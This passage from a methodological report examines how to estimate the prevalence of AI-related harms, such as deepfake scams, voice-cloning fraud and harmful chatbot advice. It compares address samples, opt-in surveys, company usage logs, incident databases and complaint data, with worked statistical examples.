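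Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after they go on the market. It gives independent researchers no right to that data.

### Victims who are not users

Victims of deepfakes and voice-cloning scams often have no account with the company whose product was used to harm them, and the account holders responsible are unlikely to report the harm. An address sample can reach these victims because people don't have to use any product to be selected.

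Loan applicants don't use the lender's AI system either, but the lender knows who they are. A regulator could draw a random sample from the lender's records and check the decisions directly, which would also catch errors that the applicants never noticed. Benefit claimants and hospital patients could be sampled in the same way. No such list exists for people affected by deepfakes and scams, so the address sample is the only realistic choice for them.

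### Combining addresses and accounts

Researchers do not have to choose one route. In a dual-frame survey, they draw one sample from each list and combine the results. The address sample represents everyone, and the account sample adds a large number of people who use a particular product. Each person in the address sample has to say whether they have an account, because those who do could have been selected from either list and would otherwise count twice. For the product's users:

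combined rate = λ × rate from the address sample + (1 − λ) × rate from the account sample

If both samples are unbiased, the best λ weights each sample in proportion to its effective sample size. Suppose 3% of adults use product X, 10% of its users suffer a harm, and the rate among everyone else is 2%. A sample of 5,000 adults would include 150 users of X. With a second sample of 3,000 accounts, λ would be 150 ÷ 3,150, or about 0.05. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points, assuming simple random sampling.

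| | Rate among users of X | Rate among all residents |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 adults | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 adults and 3,000 accounts | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The extra accounts make the estimate for X's users far more precise but hardly affect the estimate for residents, because so few residents use X. A dual-frame survey would therefore add a great deal for a regulator interested in one company but very little for a health department.

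The formula also gives the account sample 95% of the weight, so almost all of any bias in the account list passes into the combined rate. The address sample can help check for this bias because it should include people who left the product after being harmed, but 150 users are too few for a sensitive test. If the account sample found a rate of 5% when the true rate was 10%, the gap between the two samples would be only about twice its standard error.

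A biased account survey may be safer to use as a predictor. In the earlier tests, the success of small-area estimation depended on a strong local predictor, which AI harm lacks. Suppose the account survey finds only half of the true harm in every region. Its regional rates would be too low, but they would still show where harm is more common, and a Fay-Herriot model could use the address sample to correct the overall level. The approach fails if the share of missing victims varies by region, and it has not been tested for AI harm.

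### How representative is representative enough?

The strongest reason for optimism is that many decisions depend on comparing regions. If harmed users are one and a half times as likely as others to answer the survey in every region, true harm rates of 4% and 8% become estimates of 5.9% and 11.5%. The second region still has about twice the rate of the first, so an official deciding where to put a helpline would make the right choice. In the 4% region, the bias of 1.9 points is also smaller than the margin of error, which is about 2.7 points with 208 users. In a survey the size of Pew's, sampling error would often be a bigger problem than this bias at regional level.

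This reasoning fails when willingness to answer differs between groups. Suppose the true rate of harm is 4% in two groups. If harmed users are one and a half times as likely as other users to respond in the first group, and equally likely in the second, the survey will show rates of 5.9% and 4%, respectively. Such differences are most likely in groups with good reason to distrust researchers.

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, argue that surveys about AI can misrepresent marginalised people while appearing rigorous. They cite "nationally representative" UK health surveys in which the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one set of results and 6% in another. There was no similar discrepancy for the white majority. Small samples might explain part of the gap, but a sixfold difference would make a comparison of harm rates unusable.

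They also reviewed 44 academic papers with public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, 10 did not say where they found their participants, and 38 reported no testing of their materials before collecting data. They call the result an "illusion" of representation. They warn that discriminatory questions can drive some groups away, and that giving more weight to the few who remain does not make them typical of those who left.

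The review is weaker evidence against a survey like Pew's. It covers academic papers, many of which recruited people through market research companies or websites, and it leaves organisations such as Pew to future work. An address sample with phone interviews and published response rates avoids several of the faults the review describes, but its objections about trust, language and question wording still apply.

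Pew's treatment of Asian Americans shows that paying for a larger sample doesn't ensure that it represents the whole group. Gottfried and colleagues invited every Asian member of the panel and got 554 responses, far more than a proportional sample would have included. They found that 70% of Asian adults use chatbots, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group they report. But the margin of error for the group is 5.6 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 300, and the results represent only those who speak English. People with limited English may rely on a chatbot to translate a medical letter and be less able to spot a mistake in the translation. They could have one of the highest harm rates in the country, and this survey would not include them.

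As Tahaei and colleagues suggest, it would help to interview in more languages and write the questions with members of the community. A statistical model would not help, because if the survey includes no one from the group, their harm rate has to be predicted from people with similar recorded characteristics. If the survey includes a few members, partial pooling will pull the group's estimate towards everyone else's.

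## Can large opt-in surveys take the place of probability samples?

A probability sample of the general population includes few users of any one product and few people in any one county. An opt-in sample, which consists of volunteers, can be much larger for the same money. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* explains that survey companies recruit volunteers from sources such as banner ads and social media instead of choosing people at random. The companies can collect thousands of answers quickly, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part.

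### State figures from 21,000 volunteers

The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), run by several US universities, surveyed nearly 21,000 adults about AI in spring 2025. According to the Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025), 50% used at least one major AI tool. The figure was 33% in West Virginia and at least 40% in every other state. In Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*, one of the researchers calls this "perhaps the first look" at how the states compare.

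Both articles call the survey nationally representative, but its respondents were volunteers. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same wave of the survey and reports that the volunteers came through PureSpectrum, a company that combines commercial survey panels. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and race in each state, then weighted the answers to match census figures. They could not estimate a response rate, though they report that earlier results from the project agreed with probability polls and administrative records.

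The sample averages about 400 adults per state, four times as many as the Pew survey in the previous section. With 400 randomly chosen people, the margin of error for AI use would be about 5 percentage points, so chance would probably not explain West Virginia's low figure. OpenAI's *College students and ChatGPT adoption in the US* also lists West Virginia, along with Wyoming, Alaska and Montana, among the states where relatively few people aged 18 to 24 use ChatGPT, which gives the low figure some outside support.

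The published CHIP50 findings cover AI use and opinions, not harm. Even a survey of this size would include only about 200 AI users per state. At a harm rate of 4%, that means about eight cases, so state estimates of harm would still need a model.

### The claim that five million Britons were harmed

In August 2026, Uswitch, a commercial comparison and switching service, published one of the few national figures for harm from chatbots. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) is based on an online poll of 2,000 UK adults by the polling company Opinium. Opinium asked respondents whether wrong advice from a chatbot had ever "caused a real problem" for them.

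Only the 837 people who had asked AI for personal advice answered the question. Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were unsure. Those who said yes made up just under 10% of the whole sample, and Uswitch multiplied that share by 55 million adults to get 5.4 million.

The question has no timeframe, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as a real problem. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). The press release opens with the last three but leaves out embarrassment or upset. It also describes the 23% as a share of "AI users", although people who use AI only for other purposes did not answer the question. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) repeated the claim without the sample size or the wording.

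With a random sample of 2,000, the 95% interval would run from about 4.7 million to 6.1 million people. Uswitch says that Opinium weighted the sample to be nationally representative, but doesn't say how it found the respondents. If they were volunteers, the true figure could easily be outside that range.

### Why a large sample can be inaccurate

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample average:

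error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the outcome, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula follows from algebra and does not depend on a statistical model. The error equals the covariance between being in the sample and having the outcome, divided by f, and the formula rewrites that covariance as ρ times the standard deviations of the two variables.

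For 21,000 of 260 million adults, f is about 0.00008 and the middle term is 111. Suppose ρ is 0.001 even after weighting. The error is then 0.11 standard deviations, about what a random sample of 80 people would give. A true rate of AI use of 50% would appear as 55.6%, and a true harm rate of 4% as 6.2%.

Even a correlation of 0.001 can reflect a considerable difference in how likely people are to take part. AI users might be 1.25 times as likely to take part as non-users, or people who suffered a harm with a 4% rate might be 1.6 times as likely to take part as others. Recruiting more people in the same way would not reduce the error, because the ratio would stay the same. If harmed people were only 1.25 times as likely to take part, the measured harm rate would be 5.0% instead of 4%, and the survey would be as accurate as a random sample of about 425 people.

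In a probability sample where everyone responds, ρ is typically around 1 divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.00006 for US adults. It can be much larger in election polls. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and voting for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, 2.3 million respondents would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

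The problem persisted in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a YouGov poll of 60,000 people matched to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Before weighting, each state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 people, although the state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people. At a given ρ, accuracy depends on the share of the population sampled, which was similar in every state.

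*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that researchers cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone. They can calculate it for an election because officials count the votes, but there is no official count of AI harm to compare with a survey.

### Why volunteers may differ in AI use and harm

Online volunteers probably spend more time online than the average adult, which gives them more chances to use chatbots and encounter scams and deepfakes. Anyone who has a chatbot fill in paid surveys is an AI user. People who are unwell or out of work may also have more time for surveys and more reason to ask a chatbot for advice.

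Weighting by age, gender, race and education removes only the part of these differences that those variables explain. The CHIP50 weights leave out health, for example. Perlis and colleagues found at least moderate symptoms of depression in 32% of daily AI users, compared with 26% of other respondents. They cannot tell whether AI use contributes to depression. But if depressed people are more likely to join survey panels, a survey could overestimate both heavy AI use and any harm that is more common among them.

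The bias could also go the other way. Someone who lost their savings to an online scam may avoid unfamiliar websites, and a person who speaks little English is unlikely to join an English-language panel. The direction of the bias may therefore differ between types of harm.

### What happened with vaccination surveys

COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check large surveys against official records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose by May 2021:

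| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Census survey's intervals almost always missed it.

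Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau invited a random sample of households for which it had a phone number or email address, so neither survey was strictly opt-in. The errors came from people who could not be reached or did not answer, and a survey of volunteers has no random invitation to limit such errors. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race but still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

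The state results matter most for mapping harm. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate correlated with the official ranking at only 0.31, and the Census survey's at 0.26. By May these correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, perhaps because the states differed more by then. Both surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparing dates did not cancel the bias.

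A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that no single number can measure whether a survey suits every purpose, and that Meng's framework does not account for errors other than sampling bias. For example, a badly worded question about AI harm would produce wrong answers even with a perfect sample.

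### False answers and rare harms

Paid opt-in surveys also attract people who answer at random or dishonestly to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) calls them "bogus respondents". In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes.

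Almost nobody has such a licence, so nearly all of the 12% who claimed one must have answered falsely. If the same people also claimed to have suffered an AI harm, a true rate of 1% among young adults would appear as about 13%. If 3% of the 2,000 respondents in the Uswitch poll said yes to everything, they would account for almost a third of the reported harm.

Errors in opt-in polls have already misled the public. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes how an opt-in poll seemed to show that many young Americans denied the Holocaust, but Pew's probability panel found very few who did.

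False answers could also make AI harm look more common than it is in places with many young or Hispanic residents, because bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic. In Pew's earlier comparison of survey methods, errors for these groups were nearly twice as large as for all adults. Uswitch found that 40% of people aged 18 to 29 had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it with anyone, compared with 18% of all adults. The difference may be real, but false answers would produce the same pattern.

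Screening out bogus respondents does not reliably solve the problem. Pew tested three screening methods, and one of them, matching people to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

### When a biased sample is still more accurate

Bias matters less in small cells, where sampling error is large. Suppose an opt-in survey the size of CHIP50 had 109 AI users in each of the 96 cells of the running example, instead of 26. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, assuming that the probability sample is unbiased and that the opt-in sample has the same bias in every cell.

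| | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample, 26 users per cell | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Opt-in sample, 109 users per cell, bias of 1 point | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Opt-in sample, 109 users per cell, bias of 2.2 points | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Without pooling, the opt-in survey is more accurate even with the larger bias. Pooling reverses this because it removes much of the sampling error but none of the bias. With pooling, the opt-in survey is better only if its bias is below about 1.1 points, meaning that harmed users are at most 1.3 times as likely as others to take part. This threshold would be higher if the probability sample were also biased, as it may be when few people respond.

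Bradley and colleagues left open whether small-area methods applied to a small, good sample would outperform a large, biased one. In this example, the answer depends on a difference of about one percentage point in bias, and researchers cannot tell from an opt-in survey alone whether its bias is above or below the threshold.

### The record in elections

Opt-in samples have forecast some elections well. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled Xbox users, most of whom were young men. They adjusted the responses using multilevel regression and poststratification, and their forecasts were similar to those from conventional polls. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which concluded in 2013 that opt-in samples had often performed well in electoral polling but that the evidence was "less clear in other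 domains".

Elections suit opt-in surveys unusually well because a person's party and past vote strongly predict their next vote, and analysts have good figures for both. Opt-in samples do worse in surveys on a wider range of subjects. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind, with 29,937 interviews in total, and found the opt-in samples about half as accurate.

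Pollsters can also learn from past errors. Chooi corrected the 2024 sample by assuming that the correlation between responding and voting for Trump was the same as in 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. There is no earlier count of AI harm from which to estimate the bias.

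### Combining a small probability sample with a large opt-in one

Researchers can combine opt-in and probability samples. Meng advises giving a small, high-quality source far more weight than its size suggests. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) recommends supplementing a probability sample with opt-in data and calls relying on opt-in data alone "risky".

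Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested a range of methods on census survey records for 1.5 million Californians in 281 areas. The outcome was whether a person had public health insurance for people on low incomes. In each of 100 simulations, they drew a probability sample of about 7,300 people, or 26 per area, and an opt-in sample of about 74,000. People's chance of opting in depended partly on their income, which the models could not adjust for. They chose three levels of bias to match errors found in real opt-in surveys.

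| Bias in the opt-in sample | Methods clearly more accurate than a model of the probability sample alone |
|---|---|
| 3 points | Most |
| 6 points | Selection models that include the outcome, and one adaptive prior |
| 19 points | Only selection models that include the outcome |

**Selection models** estimate how likely each kind of person is to be in the opt-in sample, and give less weight to kinds that are over-represented. The most accurate version includes the outcome among the characteristics that define each kind. For example, if harmed users made up 8% of the opt-in sample but 4% of the probability sample, the model would give them less weight. Both surveys must therefore ask the same harm question. The resulting intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have.

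**Adaptive priors** use the opt-in data as a starting point for a model of the probability sample. The method compares relationships, such as the effect of age, across the two samples and relies less on the opt-in data when they disagree. When the opt-in data had a bias of 19 points, the method performed about as well as the probability sample alone. Many other methods did worse than simple direct estimates and produced intervals that almost never contained the true value.

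Kawano and colleagues also tried methods that used only the opt-in sample and census counts. With a bias of 3 or 6 points, these methods were nearly as accurate as the model of the probability sample. But about 60% of the population had the insurance, so a 6-point error was a tenth of the true rate. The same error would more than double a harm rate of 4%.

In the running example, the 2,500 users in the probability sample give a national harm rate with a standard error of 0.4 points. If the opt-in bias were the same everywhere, an analyst could use this rate to correct the opt-in sample's overall level and keep its local pattern. The typical error per cell would then be about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the probability sample alone.

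### Testing the assumption for AI harm

Using an opt-in sample alone requires transportability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who opt in have the same harm rate as everyone else. A combined design can relax this requirement by measuring the difference in harm rates, but that difference must then be similar across areas or follow a pattern that the model includes.

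The most direct test is to ask both samples the same question about a specific harm in the past year and compare the answers among people of the same age, education and frequency of AI use. With 2,500 users in the probability sample and 10,400 in the opt-in sample, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 1.2 percentage points. The opt-in survey stops being the better choice at roughly that difference.

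Regional differences are much harder to test. With 208 and 870 users in a region, a difference would have to be about 4 points, as large as the harm rate, to have the same chance of being detected. An earlier section suggested interviewing 5,000 randomly chosen users in each of two or three regions to check a small-area model. Those interviews could also test the opt-in sample, and would reduce the detectable difference in those regions to about 2 points.

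A cheaper check is to ask questions with known answers. A survey could ask about an impossible experience, like the submarine licence, or compare reported use of a product with the company's own count of its users. Failing such a check would be good evidence that something is wrong, but passing would be weaker evidence that the survey measures harm accurately because, as Bradley and colleagues warn, a survey can be accurate on one outcome and biased on another. For example, volunteers could match the population in how often they use ChatGPT and still differ in how often its advice has harmed them.

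## What product logs and incident reports can add

Companies hold logs of how people use their AI products, and journalists, regulators and complaint systems record some of the harm. Neither source gives a harm rate for a place or group. But Microsoft has used its logs to estimate AI use in every US county with a small-area model. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to a small-area estimate of AI harm. Logs and reports might supply the local predictors that a survey-based model lacks.

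### Microsoft's county model

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who actively use AI in each of 3,143 counties and similar areas. They work at Microsoft and use anonymised usage records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, that show whether people use services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They count only people with at least 90 minutes of use in a month, to filter out bots and passing users. They assign people to counties by IP address, which can place someone who lives near a border in the wrong county.

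Many counties have too few of these users for a reliable figure, so the researchers use partial pooling. Their model has two parts:

raw share ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

log-odds of μ = national baseline + age and urbanicity + state effect + neighbour effect + county noise

The raw share is the proportion of a county's Microsoft users who use AI, and μ is the underlying rate. The beta distribution describes quantities between 0% and 100%. Its mean here is μ and its variance is μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1), so κ acts much like a sample size. If μ is 20%, the raw share typically differs from μ by 4 percentage points when κ is 100 and by 0.4 points when κ is 10,000. The researchers make κ larger in counties with more data.

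The second part resembles the logistic model described earlier, except that it predicts the rate for a county instead of a person. The age predictors are the shares of residents who are under 17, aged 18 to 24, and over 65. The urbanicity predictor classes each county as metropolitan, micropolitan (roughly, a county with smaller towns) or rural. The prior on the neighbour effect pulls each county towards the average of the counties that touch it, even at a corner.

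In an invented example, a baseline of −0.8 corresponds to a rate of 31%. Being rural subtracts 0.6, which lowers the rate to 20%, and having neighbouring counties with high use adds 0.2, which raises it to 23%. The model then adjusts this estimate up or down using the county's own data. Those data largely determine the result in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Harding County, New Mexico, has only 635 residents, so its estimate comes almost entirely from the predictors and the neighbouring counties.

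A model of rare harm could not use the beta distribution in quite this way, because the distribution gives no probability to a share of exactly 0%, and about 37 of the 96 cells in the running example have no cases. A binomial model of the number of cases would avoid this problem.

### From the model to the published map

The researchers change the model's estimates in three ways before publishing them.

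A simpler estimate based on age and state replaces the model's estimate in 268 counties (8.5%), where location errors, unusual cities or an implausibly high number of Microsoft users relative to residents make the model unreliable. These counties are mostly small, with a median of about 12,000 working-age residents.

Because the logs come mainly from computers, the researchers adjust each county's figures for how many people there have a computer, a smartphone, broadband and internet access.

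A single multiplier scales all the county estimates so that their average across the working-age population matches Microsoft's national estimate of about 31%. The county data therefore determine the relative differences between counties, but not the overall level.

That level rests on some strong assumptions, which Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out for a comparison of countries. They estimate the share of people who use AI on a computer, then use the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate the share who use it on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, they assume that the two kinds of use are independent:

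share using AI = computer share + phone share − (computer share × phone share)

If both shares were 17%, for example, the formula would give 31%, but the true share could be anywhere from 17%, if the same people used AI on both devices, to 34%, if nobody used it on both. The researchers acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their figure slightly too high.

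Surveys suggest that Microsoft's figure is too low, although they define use differently. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. In the earlier example, a harm rate of 2% among residents meant a rate of 4.1% among users with Pew's figure, but it would be 6.5% with Microsoft's.

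Combining county harm rates into a state rate among users requires only the relative number of users in each county, so an error in the overall level would not matter. But the county estimates don't divide users by age, so they could supply only the total number of users for raking.

### What the map shows

AI use is about twice as common in metropolitan counties as in rural ones:

| Type of county | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI |
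|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 32.9% |
| Micropolitan | 21.8% |
| Rural | 16.2% |

The gap also appears within states, such as Minnesota, where the rate is 28.4% in metropolitan areas and 13.1% in rural areas (Axios, 2026). College towns have the highest rates. According to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), the top county or similar area is Williamsburg, Virginia, at 73.2%, where 36.2% of residents are aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) puts average use at 28.6% in counties with larger shares of people in this age group and 20.3% in the others.

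Some of this pattern is built into the estimates. The model uses age and urbanicity as predictors, so a small rural county with almost no data gets a low estimate largely because it is small and rural. A finding that AI use is low in such counties would therefore partly reflect the model's assumptions. This is less of a concern in large counties, where the estimates depend mostly on the logs.

There is some outside support at state level. West Virginia is among the lowest-use states on Microsoft's map, in the CHIP50 survey of volunteers, and on OpenAI's list of states with low use among young adults. Montana is also on OpenAI's list and near the bottom of Microsoft's ranking.

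### How the researchers tested it

No independent county figures on AI use exist to check the estimates against, so Misra and colleagues tested whether their model could predict its own results from less data. They refitted it 51 times, each time leaving out one state (or Washington, DC) and predicting AI use in that state's counties from age, urbanicity and national patterns alone.

Across 1,602 large counties, these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 percentage points on average. The full model's estimates for large counties depend mostly on the logs, so this agreement is good evidence that age and urbanicity predict the AI use recorded in the logs. It is weaker evidence about actual AI use, since any bias in the logs affects both sets of figures. The researchers also applied the same local device adjustments to both, which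 probably raised the correlation.

The comparison left out counties with 10,000 or fewer regular Microsoft users. These make up about half of all counties, and their estimates depend most on the model.

In a separate test, the researchers removed blocks of adjoining counties in each of the five most populous states and predicted AI use there with and without the neighbour effect. Including the effect reduced the typical error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but did not help in Texas or New York. The benefit of pooling across neighbouring counties is therefore modest and inconsistent even for AI use, which clearly varies from place to place, and it could be smaller still for harm.

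### What the intervals leave out

The model produces 4,000 plausible values for each county's rate, and the range of these values gives a posterior interval. But this interval describes the rate before the later adjustments. In the 268 counties where the researchers replaced the model's estimate, the interval still describes the old estimate. In the other counties, rescaling the interval would ignore the uncertainty in the device adjustments and the national figure.

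Suppose the model gives a county a rate of 20% with a standard error of 1 point, and the adjustments multiply the rate by 1.2. If the multiplier is exact, the final estimate is 24%, with an interval from about 22% to 26%. If the device adjustment is typically wrong by 10% of its value and the national level by 15%, the interval should be about 15% to 33%. Errors in the device adjustment can also change how counties rank, while an error in the national level changes every county's estimate by the same proportion and leaves the ranking as it was.

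The intervals also leave out bias in who appears in the logs. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's users may differ from other people, and that some users opt out of sharing data. If 30% of a county's Microsoft users use AI, but AI users are 10% less likely than others to share their data, the share in the logs would be 27.8%. With 100,000 people in the logs, the standard error would be only about 0.14 points, so the model's estimate would stay close to the wrong figure, which is the problem Meng describes with large samples.

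### What OpenAI's figures measure

Microsoft's logs show that someone used a chatbot but not what happened in the conversation. The company that runs the chatbot can examine the messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Star (2025) reports a similar estimate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania.

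These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the 0.15% rate still holds, at least 1.5 million of them show signs of suicidal planning each week.

The figure measures how many users are at risk, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people were presumably suicidal before they used it, and a good answer may have helped some of them. The figure also misses people who came to harm without saying anything explicit. The logs can show what the chatbot replied, but to estimate a harm rate, researchers would also need to know what the user then did and what would have happened without the chatbot, which the logs can't show.

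The weekly figure is also consistent with a yearly figure anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users showed these signs every week, to 7.8%, if different users did each week.

Detection errors matter a lot at such low rates, as they do in surveys. Suppose only 0.05% of users met the definition, and the detection system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. The company would again report 0.15%, but two thirds of the flagged users would not meet the definition. Mengesha and colleagues note OpenAI's caution that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

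The main obstacle to using the 0.15% figure for local estimates is that it covers all users, with no breakdown by place. OpenAI has started to report separately on some groups. It released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). OpenAI has so much data that it would hardly need a small-area model to produce local figures for large places. A rate of 0.15% means about 60 flagged people every week in a county with 40,000 weekly users, but only one or two in a county with 1,000, where publishing the number could put their privacy at risk.

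### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect accounts of actual harm, usually from news reports. The warning about raw counts from Mengesha and colleagues amounts to a formula:

number of reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Given the county figures above, metropolitan areas should produce about twice as many reports per resident as rural ones, even if risk per user and reporting rates were the same in both.

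Their case study of chatbots and self-harm shows how unstable the counts can be. The researchers used a language model to search the public AI Incident Database for relevant US cases and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two 2025 entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users and the other on a study of harmful chatbot characters.

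A second database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to map by county.

The totals given earlier therefore came from other sources. They showed relevant conversations tripling from 4 to 12 million, while those with a bad response rose only from 2.4 to 4 million.

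These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers applied the 0.15% rate from October 2025 to both years and to every chatbot, so the threefold rise in conversations comes entirely from their estimate of user growth. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests of its models on "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder than typical ones. The researchers assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

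Their estimate of 243 million weekly US users in December 2025 also looks too high. Pew's 49% implies about 127 million adults two months later, and there are far too few teenagers to make up the difference. This is probably because the estimate adds up the users of each chatbot, so someone who uses two is counted twice. If the overcount were the same in both years, it would cancel out of the trend, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. It would still distort a harm rate calculated from the number of users.

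Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure this way. The researchers could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, because scammers don't disclose their attempts and people rarely report the ones that fail. For voice-cloning fraud, they had to use a weak measure of exposure that covered the general population instead of the people scammers targeted.

The researchers call for prevalence surveys and company data on diffuse and private harms, and also on harms so common that a population survey would easily detect them, such as sexual deepfakes.

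### Finding over-represented groups among complaints

Complaints about one system are more useful than a collection of news stories, because the analyst may know who was exposed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* describes a method for finding groups that suffer unusually high harm, using only the complaints and the makeup of the population the system affects.

The method compares a group's share of complaints with its share of that population. Suppose 10% of a product's users live in one region, but 20% of the complaints come from there. The region is over-represented by a factor of 2. This could mean that its users suffer more harm, or that they complain more readily. To separate the two, the researchers define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. If the group's ratio is at most b times the overall ratio, then:

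relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ b

If people in the region file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6. If they might file twice as many, the lower bound falls to 1, which is no evidence of extra harm. The analyst can't estimate b from the complaints alone, and has to assume it or measure it some other way.

A second formula gives a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm, but needs even more information:

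harm rate ≥ (over-representation − F) ÷ (T − F)

Here T is how often harmed members of the group report, and F is how often unharmed members do, both relative to the average reporting rate in the whole population. In the researchers' example, over-representation is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, so the harm rate is at least 50%. If F were 1.4, the minimum would be 17%, and a moderate increase in false reporting, from an F of 1 to 1.5, would reduce it to zero.

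The test runs after every complaint and raises an alarm once a group's share is too high to be due to chance. Testing this often, and testing dozens of groups at once, would normally produce many false alarms, so the test uses a stricter threshold.

When the method was tried on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, the first alarm was for men aged 18 to 29, one of 29 groups defined by age and sex. Young men are now well known to have the highest risk. With the threshold set at twice the group's share of vaccinated people, the alarm took between 34 and 69 reports, depending on the version of the test, and would have come in February or March 2021.

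AI products are a harder case than vaccines. The government tracked who had received a vaccine, and doctors and manufacturers had to report certain problems afterwards. Even so, the vaccination data gave age and sex separately, so the researchers multiplied the two, as in the synthetic tables described earlier. For a chatbot, only the company knows roughly who its users are. Microsoft's county estimates could help with complaints about AI in general, but they do not show how many people in a county use a particular product.

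The method also cannot show that a group is safe. If people in one community suffer twice the average rate of harm but are half as likely to report it, their share of complaints will equal their share of users, and the test will never flag them. Small groups are also harder to flag. Depending on its version, the test would need roughly 10 to 100 times as many complaints in the database to flag a group that makes up 1% of users as to flag an equally over-represented group that makes up 10%.

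### Logs and complaints as predictors

Like the biased account survey described earlier, complaints can be a useful predictor even if they miss most of the harm. If one in a hundred harmed users complains in every area, complaints per user will be proportional to the harm rate, and the probability survey can correct for the undercount.

The usefulness of complaints depends on how much willingness to report varies between cells. In the running example, harm rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points, which is half the mean. The table assumes that reporting varies independently of harm, that every cell has plenty of complaints, and that the analyst knows how complaints relate to harm.

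| Standard deviation of reporting rates, relative to their mean | Share of true differences that complaints explain | Typical error with 26 users per cell (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 76% | 0.9 |
| One half | 44% | 1.4 |
| Equal to the mean | 17% | 1.7 |
| No complaint data | 0% | 1.8 |

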